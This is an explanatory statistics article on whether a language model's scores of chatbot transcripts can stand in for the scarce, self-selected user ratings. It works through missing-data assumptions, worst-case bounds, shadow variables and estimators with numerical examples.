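# Using large language model ratings as a stand-in for missing human judgements: what the proxy can and cannot identify

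## Missing ratings and what the data say without a model

Companies that run chatbots and online service desks usually keep a transcript of every conversation. Most also ask users to rate the conversation, with a thumbs up or down or a number of stars, but most users don't, and the ratings that do arrive are unrepresentative. A large language model, the kind of program behind most current chatbots, can read and score every transcript, so a company could use its scores in place of the missing human ratings. Whether that works, and for which purposes, is a problem in the statistics of missing data. Survey researchers faced the same problem long before language models existed, whenever people declined to answer a question. The first question is how much the few human ratings alone can reveal about average satisfaction across all users.

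### How few people rate, and which ones

Zhao, Patterson and colleagues, in *From Metrics to Meaning*, describe an Amazon production chatbot on which fewer than 5% of responses receive any feedback. In March its users asked 6,616 questions and left 212 ratings, 31 of them thumbs up and 181 thumbs down. In February they asked 1,413 questions and left 58 ratings, 48 of them negative.

Other systems receive fewer ratings. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google and found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Users of Asta, an AI research assistant, rated fewer than 2% of its reports, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), which instead measures success by clicks on links. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues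 (2026) found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant, a rate of 0.16%.

Users chose which of Amazon's 6,616 questions to rate, and this self-selection is a bigger problem than the small number of ratings. If the 212 ratings came from a random draw of the questions, they would put the share of satisfied users within about seven percentage points, nineteen times out of twenty. *The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, 2020) draws on more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms, together with experiments and surveys. It traces the concentration of ratings at the two ends of the scale partly to people with extreme opinions being more likely to write a review. That evidence is about products, but the mechanism carries over easily to chatbots. About 85% of the March ratings are negative, and nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether the chatbot was that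 bad or whether satisfied users mostly didn't leave ratings.

Dissatisfied users may not always be the most likely to leave a rating. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants given scenarios with unhelpful answers readily used the thumbs buttons. When they considered a response more serious, such as a potentially harmful one, some skipped the buttons and looked for a reporting option or a support link. Ratings on a system like that could under-represent the very worst experiences and over-represent the merely annoying ones. For earnings surveys, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, cite evidence that people at the bottom and top of the distribution are the least likely, rather than the most likely, to report what they earn.

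Some users don't rate a conversation for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback at some point. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Of the 78 who had used none of the built-in feedback features, about a third did not know the option existed, which was the most common reason.

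### Notation, and the model as a judge

Four symbols are enough to state the problem.

- Y is the human rating, the score a user gave or would have given to the interaction, on a scale from 1 to M.
- R is the response indicator, 1 if the user left a rating and 0 if the rating is missing.
- F is the model rating, the discrete score that a language model assigns after reading the transcript. It exists for every interaction.
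- X stands for the covariates, meaning recorded facts about the user or the interaction, such as how often the person uses the service or what the question was about.

Under this definition, users who give no rating also have a value of Y. This is a simplification, since some people close the window without forming an opinion, but without it the population average would be undefined.

Researchers call a language model that produces F a judge. The operator gives the judge the conversation and a prompt explaining the scale, and the judge returns one of the permitted scores. Hong and colleagues gave the model the earlier dialogue, the user's question and the assistant's response, and had it predict whether the user's reaction was positive or negative. Nam and colleagues had the model score the tone of the user's next message on a five-level scale, from extremely negative to extremely positive,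 as a clue to how the user received the previous answer.

F and Y are different variables and can differ widely. On a test set with equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied users, where guessing would score 50%, the best of the 26 general-purpose models that Hong and colleagues tried was right 75.3% of the time. It recognised 89.1% of the satisfied users but only 61.5% of the dissatisfied ones, and all 26 models leaned towards positive ratings. Some of what users know may also be hard for a model to infer from the text. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found that a model judge often failed to prefer a response that had fixed a problem only because a user had pointed it out.

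### Three ways for ratings to go missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what R depends on.

Ratings are missing completely at random if R is independent of both Y and X. For example, a chatbot produces such data if it asks a randomly chosen one in twenty users for a rating and everyone it asks answers. The average among respondents then estimates the average among all users without correction.

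Ratings are missing at random if R is independent of Y given X. Suppose daily users rate more often than occasional users, but within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied users rate equally often. The raw average then over-represents daily users. The analyst can correct this by averaging the ratings within each group and weighting each group by its share of all conversations, which the platform knows.

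Ratings are missing not at random if R still depends on Y after conditioning on X. For example, a chatbot's dissatisfied users might rate three times as often as its satisfied users within every group the platform can distinguish. Reweighting the groups no longer helps, because the ratings within each group are skewed.

Analysts hope that a rich enough X will turn the third situation into the second. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) state this assumption for chatbots, with conversation topic as X. They assume that, within a topic, whether a user leaves feedback is statistically independent of whether the answer was good. They call this a strong assumption, though weaker than taking the raw average at face value. It is hard to believe in the typical case, because even among conversations about debugging, a developer whose program is still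 broken can be more likely to leave feedback than one whose program works.

### Identification and estimation

In an invented example, a service handles 100,000 conversations, and users would rate 70% of them good if asked. Satisfied users leave a rating 5% of the time and dissatisfied users 15% of the time. The service therefore receives 3,500 good ratings from 70,000 satisfied users and 4,500 bad ratings from 30,000 dissatisfied ones. Because dissatisfied users respond more often, only 43.75% of the 8,000 ratings are good, more than 26 points below the true share.

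The usual margin of error does not reflect this. With 8,000 ratings, it is about 1.1 percentage points either way, so an analyst who treats the respondents as a random sample would report a range of 42.7% to 44.8%. Ten times as many conversations would cut the margin to about a third of a point, but the range would still be centred on the same wrong number.

Estimation and identification are separate problems. Estimation means getting from a finite sample to the distribution behind it, and more data solve that problem. Identification means getting from that distribution, even when it is known perfectly, to the quantity of interest. Statisticians call a quantity identified when the distribution of the observable data, together with the stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. Charles Manski, the economist who did most to develop the study of quantities that data only partly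 determine, writes in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) that "data alone do not suffice" and that inference always needs assumptions about the population and the sampling process.

In the example the identification problem comes down to the two response rates, which the platform never sees. It sees only how many good and how many bad ratings arrived, and very different populations produce the same counts:

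| Truly good conversations | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Ratings received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 100% | 4.7% | 3,500 good, 4,500 bad |
| 43.75% | 8% | 8% | 3,500 good, 4,500 bad |
| 70% | 5% | 15% | 3,500 good, 4,500 bad |
| 95.5% | 3.7% | 100% | 3,500 good, 4,500 bad |

In the second row, ratings are missing completely at random. No test on the received ratings can distinguish this case from the third row, because the two differ only in what the users who gave no rating think. For the same reason, no analysis of the ratings and covariates can show that ratings are missing at random within groups. An analyst can only argue for that assumption from knowledge of the service.

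Outside knowledge about response rates would narrow down the share of conversations that are good. The odds that a conversation is good equal the odds among respondents multiplied by the ratio of dissatisfied users' response rate to satisfied users' response rate. With 3,500 good and 4,500 bad ratings and a ratio of 3, the odds are 7 to 3, which gives the true share of 70%. An analyst who assumes only that the ratio is between 1.5 and 6 would get a range of 54% to 82%.

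Morandi and Viswanathan tested a more elaborate version of this idea in a simulation. They took about 10,000 model answers and treated scores from the language model GPT-4 as the truth, which made 62.5% of the answers good. They then simulated users who respond more often when dissatisfied, up to ten times as often in some topics. The raw feedback average was 26%. A statistical model that assumed no link between quality and response within a topic produced 95% intervals that were typically under 6 points wide, and none contained the true value in 50 simulated runs. A second model used the same data plus rough prior beliefs about the response rates, including that dissatisfied users respond a few times as often as satisfied ones. Its intervals were typically 40 points wide and contained the true value in all 50 runs.

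The narrow intervals failed because the first model dealt only with estimation. The second model's success also warrants some caution, because its priors were close to the behaviour built into the simulation. An operator can read the number of thumbs down per thumbs up from any feedback channel, but not the ratio of response rates. Morandi and Viswanathan are therefore wrong to say that any channel provides the necessary facts. In the running example, the counts are 9 to 7 and the response rates are 3 to 1, and calculating one ratio from the other requires knowing how many users were satisfied.

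### The worst-case interval

It is possible to go some way with no assumption about why ratings are missing. The average over everybody splits into a part for respondents and a part for the silent:

E[Y] = P(R=1) · E[Y | R=1] + P(R=0) · E[Y | R=0]

The platform can estimate the response rate P(R=1), the missing share P(R=0) and the respondents' average E[Y | R=1]. Only the average among silent users, E[Y | R=0], is out of reach. On a scale from 1 to M, however, it cannot be lower than 1 or higher than M. Giving every missing rating the lowest score yields the smallest possible average, and giving every missing rating the highest score yields the largest:

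lowest = P(R=1) · E[Y | R=1] + P(R=0) · 1

highest = P(R=1) · E[Y | R=1] + P(R=0) · M

Subtracting the lower bound from the upper bound gives a width of (M − 1) · P(R=0). The respondents' scores cancel, so the width depends only on the length of the scale and the share of missing ratings. The range between the bounds is the identification interval, the set of all values compatible with the observable data and the assumptions. Here the only assumption is the limits of the scale. Chen and colleagues, who rederive Manski's result as the solution of a pair of linear programs, stress that the interval is sharp, which means that each value inside it is produced by some population that fits the observed data perfectly, so no method can shorten the interval without adding information or an assumption.

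Survey statisticians computed bounds of this sort as early as the 1950s but largely gave them up as too wide to be useful. Manski's work brought them back into favour among economists. Their advantage is that they remain valid without untestable assumptions about the missing data. Horowitz and Manski (1995) point out that when a survey has nonresponse, analysts generally need such assumptions to get a single answer.

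At typical feedback rates, the bounds are very wide. If 95% of ratings on a five-point scale are missing, the bounds are 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 points apart on a scale that spans 4. If the respondents average 3.0, the average over all users could be anywhere from 1.10 to 4.90.

For a yes-or-no rating, with good coded as 1 and bad as 0, the width of the range equals the share of ratings that are missing. In the running example, 92,000 of the 100,000 ratings are missing. If every silent user was dissatisfied, 3,500 conversations were good, or 3.5%. If every silent user was satisfied, 95,500 were good, or 95.5%. These are the first and last rows of the table above. For Amazon's March figures, the same arithmetic puts the satisfied share between 0.5% and 97.3%.

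Only a higher response rate narrows an interval of this kind. The interval does not reflect sampling error, so even a hundred million conversations with the same response rates would leave it unchanged. To narrow it to 10 points, the platform would need ratings from 90% of its users. A company that tries two versions of a chatbot and receives ratings on 8% of conversations from each cannot use the worst-case intervals to say which version users prefer without further assumptions.

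Even a mild assumption can narrow the interval considerably. If satisfied users never rate more often than dissatisfied ones, the lower end of the running example's interval rises from 3.5% to 43.75%, the respondents' average, while the upper end stays at 95.5%. Some participants skipped the thumbs rating when the problem was serious, which is a reason to consider this assumption more carefully than many operators would before accepting it.

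Recorded facts about users do not narrow the worst-case interval by themselves. An analyst can compute one interval for daily users and another for occasional users, but averaging the two, weighted by group size, gives the same interval as for everyone. A model rating on every transcript does not narrow it either, unless the analyst assumes something that links the model ratings to the missing human ratings. One example is the exclusion assumption, under which the model scores respondents and non-respondents alike if they have the same true rating. Without an assumption like this, 100,000 model ratings still leave the answer between 3.5% and 95.5%.

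## Two rival assumptions about the model's rating

Only respondents have both a model rating and a human rating. To infer the missing human ratings from the model ratings, we therefore have to assume that some part of the relation between F and Y is the same for nonrespondents as for respondents. There are two natural choices for that part, and they can give answers 20 percentage points apart on the same data.

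### What each assumption holds fixed

The exclusion assumption is that F is independent of R given Y and X:

P(F | Y, X, R=1) = P(F | Y, X, R=0)

The model's error pattern is the distribution of its score F for each value of the user's opinion Y. Under the exclusion assumption, this pattern is the same for users who left a rating and users who didn't, provided they have the same covariates. If the model scores 30% of dissatisfied respondents' conversations as good, it makes the same mistake for 30% of dissatisfied non-respondents with the same covariates.

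The imputation assumption is that Y is independent of R given F and X:

P(Y | F, X, R=1) = P(Y | F, X, R=0)

Under this assumption, respondents and non-respondents whose conversations have the same covariates and the same model score are equally likely to be satisfied. For example, if two thirds of the respondents with given covariates and a score of "good" were satisfied, then so were two thirds of the non-respondents with those covariates and that score. This is the missing-at-random assumption with the model's score, F, added to the covariates.

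Medical testing involves the same distinction. A test might detect 80% of infections and give false alarms for 30% of healthy people wherever doctors use it. The share of positive results that are real infections will still be higher in a ward full of sick people than in a random sample of the town. A doctor who assumes that the error rates are the same in both groups is making an exclusion assumption, while one who assumes that the share of real infections among positive results is the same is making an imputation assumption.

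Exclusion also implies that users with the same opinion respond equally often, whatever score the model gave their transcripts. Imputation instead implies equal response rates among users whose transcripts got the same score, whatever their opinion. Under imputation, dissatisfied users can therefore respond more often only to the extent that the model's score (or a covariate) reflects their dissatisfaction.

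Neither assumption requires an accurate model. Chen and colleagues point out that random noise satisfies the exclusion assumption. So does a perfect copy of Y, or a score that is always one star too high for a particular group of users. But if F is noise, conditioning on it changes nothing, so the imputation assumption becomes the claim that ratings are missing at random given X alone, which may not hold.

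### Where the exclusion assumption comes from

Economists have usually handled selective samples with an instrument, a variable that affects whether the outcome appears in the data but is unrelated to the outcome itself. *A new instrumental method for dealing with endogenous selection* (D'Haultfoeuille, 2010) argues that this strategy is likely to fail when the outcome drives selection, as it does when unhappy users rate more often. The paper proposes using a variable that is independent of selection given the outcome. It applies the method to estimate the effect of repeating a year in French primary schools, and shows that weaker conditions still give bounds if the independence fails.

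Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, call such a variable a shadow variable. They define it as a variable that is associated with the outcome given X and independent of response given the outcome and X.

Their first example is a study of children's mental health in Connecticut, which Ibrahim, Lipsitz and Horton analysed in 2001. The researchers wanted to know how many pupils had abnormal psychological symptoms according to their teachers, but some teachers returned no report. Whether a report was missing could depend on what the teacher would have written, even after adjusting for the child's physical health and the parents' household status. Every child also had a separate report from a parent, which probably agrees to a large extent with the teacher's. Miao and colleagues argue that the parent's report is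 unlikely to be related to whether the teacher responds, once the teacher's view of the child is held fixed. The parent's report could then serve as a shadow variable.

Their own analysis uses data from a Chinese survey in which some homeowners couldn't state the current value of their homes. Most remembered the original price, which is closely related to the current value. But among homes with the same current value and location, the original price probably has little to do with whether the owner knows the current value.

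For yes-or-no variables, a shadow variable is enough to recover the full distribution. Miao and colleagues credit this result to Ma, Geng and Hu (2003) and explain it by counting. There are five unknowns: three for the joint distribution of the outcome and the shadow variable, and two for the response rates at each value of the outcome. The data also supply five numbers: three from the joint distribution among respondents, one from the shadow variable's distribution among non-respondents, and the overall response rate. The association between the two variables guarantees that the five equations have a single solution. Longer scales need a stronger condition, called completeness. Chen and colleagues require neither completeness nor the association, so they call F a weak shadow variable.

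In *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2015), a shadow variable may be a proxy for the outcome or a mismeasured version of it that exists for everyone. A model rating fits this description. An important difference from the Connecticut study is that the parents reported separately from the teachers, while the model reads a transcript that the user helped to write.

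### Four estimates from the same counts

In the running example, 70,000 of 100,000 conversations are good, and 3,500 satisfied and 4,500 dissatisfied users leave a rating. Suppose the model scores 80% of good conversations and 30% of bad ones as good, and that these rates are the same for respondents and non-respondents, so that the exclusion assumption holds. The platform then has these counts:

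| | Model rating good | Model rating bad |
|---|---|---|
| User rated the conversation good | 2,800 | 700 |
| User rated the conversation bad | 1,350 | 3,150 |
| No user rating | 60,850 | 31,150 |

The simplest estimate is the **raw model average**. The model rates 65,000 of the 100,000 conversations as good, or 65%. This is 5 percentage points below the true share, because the model misses 14,000 good conversations and rates 9,000 bad ones as good. With a different mix of satisfied and dissatisfied users, these errors could cancel out or make the estimate too high.

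**Imputation** uses the respondents to work out what each score means. Among the 4,150 respondents whose conversations the model scored as good, 2,800 were satisfied, or 67.5%. Among the 3,850 whose conversations it scored as bad, 700 were satisfied, or 18.2%. The analyst applies these shares to all conversations:

0.65 × 0.675 + 0.35 × 0.182 = 0.502

The estimate is 50.2%, almost 20 points too low. Dissatisfied users are more likely to respond, so a "good" score is wrong more often for respondents than for non-respondents.

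**Prediction-powered inference**, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the model's average and corrects it with the average error on the conversations where a human rating exists. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give this version for a mean:

estimate = average of F over all conversations + average of (Y − F) over respondents

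If the respondents are a random sample, their average error is a fair estimate of the model's average error on all conversations. A random sample of 8,000 conversations from the example would contain about 5,600 good ones, and the model would score about 5,200 as good. The average error would be 400 in 8,000, or 5 percentage points, and adding this to 65% gives the correct 70%. The correction works however poor the model is, although a poor model makes the estimate less precise.

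The actual respondents chose whether to rate their conversations. They gave 3,500 good ratings, while the model rated 4,150 of the same conversations as good, so the average of Y − F is −650/8,000, or −8.1 points, and the estimate becomes 65 − 8.1 = 56.9%. The correction has the wrong sign because the model underestimates the share of good conversations overall but overestimates it among respondents. It rates a fifth of good conversations as bad and three in ten bad ones as good, and although most conversations are good, most of the respondents' conversations are bad.

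Song and colleagues also describe a version that averages the model's ratings over only the conversations that people did not rate. With a random sample, the two versions have the same expected value. Here the second version gives 58.0%, so the two differ by more than a percentage point even with unlimited data.

**Inversion** uses the exclusion assumption. The analyst reads the model's error rates from the respondents: 2,800 of 3,500 satisfied users got a "good" score (80%), as did 1,350 of 4,500 dissatisfied users (30%). If θ is the share of all conversations that are good, the overall share of "good" scores has to satisfy

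0.65 = 0.80 × θ + 0.30 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (0.65 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.70

The estimate is 70%, which is correct. The denominator, J, is the model's rate of "good" scores on truly good conversations minus its rate on truly bad ones.

### Two populations that fit the same table

Inversion gave the right answer because the example was built to satisfy the exclusion assumption. A population that satisfies the imputation assumption can produce exactly the same table. The two populations differ only in how the 92,000 users who left no rating felt:

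| Users who left no rating | If exclusion holds | If imputation holds |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, model rating good | 53,200 | 41,055 |
| Dissatisfied, model rating good | 7,650 | 19,795 |
| Satisfied, model rating bad | 13,300 | 5,664 |
| Dissatisfied, model rating bad | 17,850 | 25,486 |
| Good conversations overall, including rated ones | 70.0% | 50.2% |

Each column adds up to the same 60,850 "good" scores and 31,150 "bad" scores. The platform sees only those totals, so it cannot determine from its data which column is correct.

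The columns describe different users. Dissatisfied users rate three times as often as satisfied ones if exclusion holds, but only about 1.3 times as often (9.0% against 7.0%) if imputation holds. The model's error rates also differ. In the imputation column, the model scores 88% of satisfied non-respondents' conversations as good, compared with 80% for satisfied respondents. Among dissatisfied users, it scores 44% of non-respondents' conversations as good, compared with 30% for respondents. This could happen with a single model and prompt if, for example, dissatisfied users who leave without rating also complain less in the conversation.

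No estimate does well in both populations:

| Method | Estimate | Error if exclusion holds (truth 70.0%) | Error if imputation holds (truth 50.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents' average | 43.8% | −26.3 points | −6.5 points |
| Raw model average | 65.0% | −5.0 | +14.8 |
| Imputation | 50.2% | −19.8 | 0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 56.9% | −13.1 | +6.7 |
| Inversion | 70.0% | 0 | +19.8 |

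Prediction-powered inference is wrong in both columns. It would be right if the model's average error were the same for respondents and non-respondents, but neither assumption implies that. The example gives no reason to treat 56.9% as a compromise, because nothing in it makes the middle more likely than the ends.

The data can sometimes rule out the exclusion assumption. Under exclusion, the share of "good" scores among non-respondents has to lie between 30%, the rate if all of them were dissatisfied, and 80%, the rate if all were satisfied. Setting aside sampling error, a share of 85% would refute the assumption. The actual share is 66.1% in both populations, so the data don't rule out exclusion in either. The data don't provide even this weak check on the imputation assumption, because it concerns the value of Y among people whose Y is never observed.

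### Why the two assumptions rarely hold together

Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, a lecture for economists, show that both assumptions can be roughly true only in special cases. They consider settings where researchers have correct measurements in one place or period and only machine predictions in another, such as a forest survey in one region and satellite images of a second. They call the exclusion assumption "measurement stability" and the imputation assumption "outcome stability". The same algebra applies here, with respondents and non-respondents in place of the two regions.

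Their result covers a yes-or-no outcome that takes both values in each group. Both assumptions can hold only if the share of good outcomes is the same in the two groups or if the prediction reveals the outcome perfectly.

The reason is clearest in terms of odds. Within either group, Bayes' rule gives

odds of good given the score = odds of good in the group × P(score | good) / P(score | bad)

Under exclusion, the last ratio is the same for respondents and non-respondents. For a "good" score in the example, it is 0.80 / 0.30, or about 2.7. Before the score is considered, the odds that a user is satisfied are 0.78 among respondents and 2.6 among non-respondents. Multiplying by the ratio gives odds of about 2.1 and 7.0, so a user with a "good" score has a 67% chance of being satisfied among respondents and an 87% chance among non-respondents. The imputation assumption requires these chances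 to be equal, which is possible only if the two groups start from the same odds or if the ratio is zero or infinite for every score, so that the score alone determines whether the user is satisfied.

With covariates, the same argument applies within each group of users that X defines. Unless the model is perfect, both assumptions can hold together only if respondents and non-respondents are equally satisfied within every group. Ratings are then missing at random given X, and an analyst could remove the bias by reweighting the human ratings, without a model.

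Dell and Rambachan connect this to a known result about algorithmic fairness. Suppose a court uses a risk score for two groups of defendants with different reoffending rates. If the score is imperfect, it cannot both correspond to the same risk in each group and have the same error rates in each group. The fairness debate is about which property a score should have, but when human ratings are missing, the question is which property the model's score has.

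The lecture also gives formulas for the error that results from choosing the wrong assumption. In these formulas, θ₁ is the share of good conversations among respondents and θ₀ is the share among non-respondents. The reliability, κ, is the share of the variation in Y that F accounts for among respondents. For yes-or-no ratings, κ is the squared correlation between F and Y.

- If exclusion holds and the analyst imputes, the estimate for non-respondents is θ₁ + κ(θ₀ − θ₁).
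- If imputation holds and the analyst inverts, the estimate for non-respondents is θ₁ + (θ₀ − θ₁)/κ.

In the running example, the correlation among respondents is 0.496, so κ is about 0.246. If exclusion holds, θ₁ is 43.75% and θ₀ is 72.3%, a gap of 28.5 points. Imputation then keeps only about a quarter of the gap and gives estimates of 50.8% for non-respondents and, as before, 50.2% overall. If imputation holds, the true gap is only 7.0 points. Inversion then multiplies it by about four and gives estimates of 72.3% for non-respondents and 70% overall.

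Wrongly using imputation therefore pulls the estimate towards the respondents' average, and wrongly using inversion pushes it away. A similar calculation shows that, under exclusion, prediction-powered inference closes a share J of the gap between the respondents' average and the overall average. Here J is 0.5, so the estimate is 43.75% plus half of the 26.25-point gap, or 56.9%.

The choice matters in published research too. Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024), in *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, surveyed papers in general-interest economics journals from 2015 to 2024 that measured outcomes with satellites or similar sources. Half of them explicitly trained a predictor in one sample and used its predictions as outcomes in an experiment, which is a form of imputation. In data from an Indian programme that paid farmers not to burn crop residue, this approach appears to understate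 the programme's effect by 47%. That figure depends on the exclusion assumption, which is reasonable there because burning a field changes how it looks from above, but the comparison doesn't test it.

Rambachan and colleagues also show that prediction-powered inference can be biased in their setting if its correction comes from a different population. This happens when the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated units isn't the same in the two populations.

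### Tests on data where the truth is known

Song and colleagues tested prediction-powered methods on 46,418 observations of American housing prices, each with a true price and a price predicted from satellite images. They hid most of the true prices and tried to recover the relationship between price and income, night-time light and road length.

When Song and colleagues chose the labelled homes at random, the standard method and a refinement called PPI++ gave essentially unbiased estimates, with narrower confidence intervals than the labelled homes alone. They then made expensive homes more likely to keep their labels, giving homes above the 60th or 80th percentile of price 2, 5 or 10 times the weight of other homes in the draw. Every method was biased under this selection, including five prediction-powered methods and the ordinary analysis of the labelled homes. The bias generally grew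 with the strength of the selection. Some estimates were close to the truth, but Song and colleagues describe this as incidental.

The test estimated a set of regression coefficients rather than an average, so the size of the errors doesn't carry over to satisfaction scores. But the strength of the selection is realistic, since the threefold difference in response rates in the running example is well within the range tested. None of the methods tested used the exclusion assumption, so the result is evidence against applying these methods to self-selected labels, but it doesn't show whether a method that models the selection would have done better.

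Dell and Rambachan report a test that did include such a method. Alsharif, Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2026) simulated forest-conservation experiments with satellite data from the Democratic Republic of Congo, Brazil and Indonesia. The experimental areas had more forest than the areas with correct measurements, and the exclusion assumption held by construction. An estimator based on exclusion was approximately unbiased, while the alternatives were severely biased, even though the satellite predictions separated forested from unforested land almost perfectly. The design favoured the exclusion-based estimator, just as a simulation in which the imputation assumption held by construction would have favoured imputation.

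### What doubly robust estimators protect against

Analysts who worry about missing ratings often turn to a doubly robust estimator. It combines a prediction of each rating, μ, with an estimate of each conversation's probability of receiving a rating, π:

estimate = average over all conversations of [ μ + R × (Y − μ) / π ]

The first term fills in a predicted rating, μ, for every conversation. The second corrects these predictions using the human ratings that exist, giving more weight to kinds of conversation that people seldom rate. The estimate converges to the true value if either μ or π, the probability that a conversation receives a human rating, is correct. Prediction-powered inference is the special case in which μ is the model's rating and π is the same for every conversation.

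In *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) apply this estimator to user ratings of language models. They assume that ratings are missing at random given the covariates, and that every kind of conversation has some chance of being rated. The covariates can include a numerical summary of the text and, in one version, the earlier conversation and ratings. They acknowledge that the missing-at-random assumption may fail if something unrecorded affects who responds, and suggest a sensitivity analysis for that case.

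Zeng and colleagues' contribution is mainly about the margin of error. Ratings from one user tend to be similar, so they contain less information than the same number of ratings from different users. The team tested its method on 81,937 messages from 9,808 conversation trees in OpenAssistant, a public collection with human ratings of quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. They deleted ratings using a rule based on the text, the language and whether the message came from the user or the assistant. The average of the remaining ratings was biased, and the doubly robust estimates were closer to the truth. For humour, the interval contained the true average only when it accounted for the grouping of messages.

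The rule for deleting ratings satisfied the missing-at-random assumption, so the test measures how well the estimator works when that assumption is true. It provides no evidence about whether real users' decisions to rate satisfy the assumption. The estimator can become unstable when response probabilities are close to zero, a practical concern for services where users rate fewer than 1% of conversations.

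Adding the model's score to the covariates of a doubly robust estimator means making the imputation assumption. In the running example, 6.4% of conversations with a "good" score and 11.0% of those with a "bad" score receive a rating. Weighting the 2,800 and 700 good ratings by the inverse of these rates gives about 43,855 and 6,364 satisfied users, or 50.2% of all conversations, which is exactly the imputation estimate. If exclusion is the true assumption, this estimate is almost 20 percentage points too low, even though μ and π both correctly describe the observable data. Double robustness protects against mistakes in the two fitted models, but not against a wrong assumption about the users who gave no rating.

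*The Measurement Revolution* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review of measurement with AI, recommends essentially the same formula for a case where its assumption is safe. In that case, the researcher chooses which documents human experts will label, and so knows each document's probability of selection. Drawing the documents at random guarantees that what the researcher learns from the labelled ones applies to the rest. When users decide for themselves whether to leave a rating, an analyst who uses the formula has to assume that what they learn from rated cases applies to unrated ones.

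Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen describe three doubly robust estimators that use a shadow variable and rely on the exclusion assumption. The estimators need models for outcomes and response, plus a third model of how strongly non-response depends on the outcome. They tolerate an error in either of the first two models but not in the third. In the running example, the odds of leaving no rating are 19 to 1 for satisfied users and about 5.7 to 1 for dissatisfied users, a ratio of 3.4. Methods that assume ratings are missing at random set this ratio to 1 within groups that share the same covariates. A shadow variable lets the analyst estimate the ratio from the data, but the estimate depends on the exclusion assumption being true.

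## When the exclusion assumption holds and when it fails

Inversion recovers the true share of satisfied users only if the exclusion assumption holds, so an analyst needs to judge this for each model, prompt and service. The assumption fails if, among users with the same opinion and covariates, the model's score is still related to whether they left a rating.

### Scores that pass and scores that fail

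Random noise and a perfect copy of Y both satisfy the exclusion assumption, whatever the covariates are. A score with a fixed bias for one group of users also satisfies it if X records the group, but can violate it if X doesn't.

Suppose the model scores every business customer's conversation one star too high, the platform doesn't record which customers are businesses, and business customers respond more often than others. Among users who would give three stars, a model rating of four then identifies the business customers, who are more likely to respond, so exclusion fails. Whether exclusion holds depends on both the score and the covariates, so an analyst can't establish it by examining the model alone.

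Chatbot versions can be groups of this kind. Companies often compare two versions by showing each to a random half of their users and having a model judge both. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which the new version passes 65% of tasks, 2 percentage points more than the old one, but the judge is 3 points less likely to recognise a pass from the new version. The pass rate measured by the judge therefore falls by 0.25 points. The figures imply that J is 0.85 for the old version, so the judge would shrink the improvement to 1.7 points even if it treated both versions alike. Missing a further 3% of the 65% that pass takes off another 1.95 points. Human labels would reveal this difference in how the judge treats the versions only if they covered both.

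Politeness is a harder case because it can affect both the score and the decision to rate. Suppose that half of the 30,000 dissatisfied users in the running example are polite and half are blunt, and that nothing changes for satisfied users. The model scores 50% of the polite users' conversations as good but only 10% of the blunt users', so the average is still 30%. Polite users leave a rating 5% of the time and blunt users 25% of the time, so the average is still 15%.

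Most of the dissatisfied respondents are now blunt: 3,750 out of 4,500. The model scores only 750 of the 4,500 conversations as good, or 16.7%, so it appears to be better at spotting dissatisfaction than it is. Inversion gives

θ = (0.65 − 0.167) / (0.80 − 0.167) = 0.763

The true share is still 70%. The error would go the other way if polite users were the ones who rated more often.

Conversation length could cause a similar problem. A model may treat length as a sign of difficulty, and a user who stays for twenty messages may be more likely to be there when the rating buttons appear. Length is easy to record and include in X. Some transcripts also contain direct evidence of R, such as a user's threat to leave one star or an automatic message thanking the user for the rating. An analyst should remove such passages before the model scores the transcript.

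### Dividing up the transcript

Chen and colleagues divide the information in a transcript, W, into three parts. W_R may directly affect the decision to respond, and may also be related to the rating; their example is the customer's personality. W_Y is information about the rating, such as how well the system completed the task, that has no further connection to responding once we hold fixed the rating, W_R and the platform's ordinary records. W_0 is everything else, which is relevant to neither the rating nor the decision to respond.

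The model's score F should capture W_Y. The analyst summarises W_R separately, for example with a second prompt that classifies the type of customer, and adds the result to X. In the politeness example, the second prompt would score politeness, and the analyst would invert separately for polite and blunt users.

Including W_R in X removes the bias that arises when the score picks up traits like politeness. It also deals with a less obvious problem, which can arise even when the score contains no trace of W_R, because those traits can affect the human rating. Keeping personality out of the scoring prompt deals only with the first problem.

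For the scoring prompt, Chen and colleagues recommend asking about service quality, the correctness of answers, or whether the customer completed the task. They advise against giving the model demographics, past interactions or detailed descriptions of the user's personality. These details might help the model predict the rating, but they also make the score more likely to reflect the user's readiness to respond.

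This division is useful, but it doesn't guarantee exclusion. W_Y is defined as the part of the transcript that meets the independence condition, but a prompt about task completion may extract other parts too. A message like "this is the third time I've asked" is evidence both that the answers were poor and that the user is persistent enough to complain.

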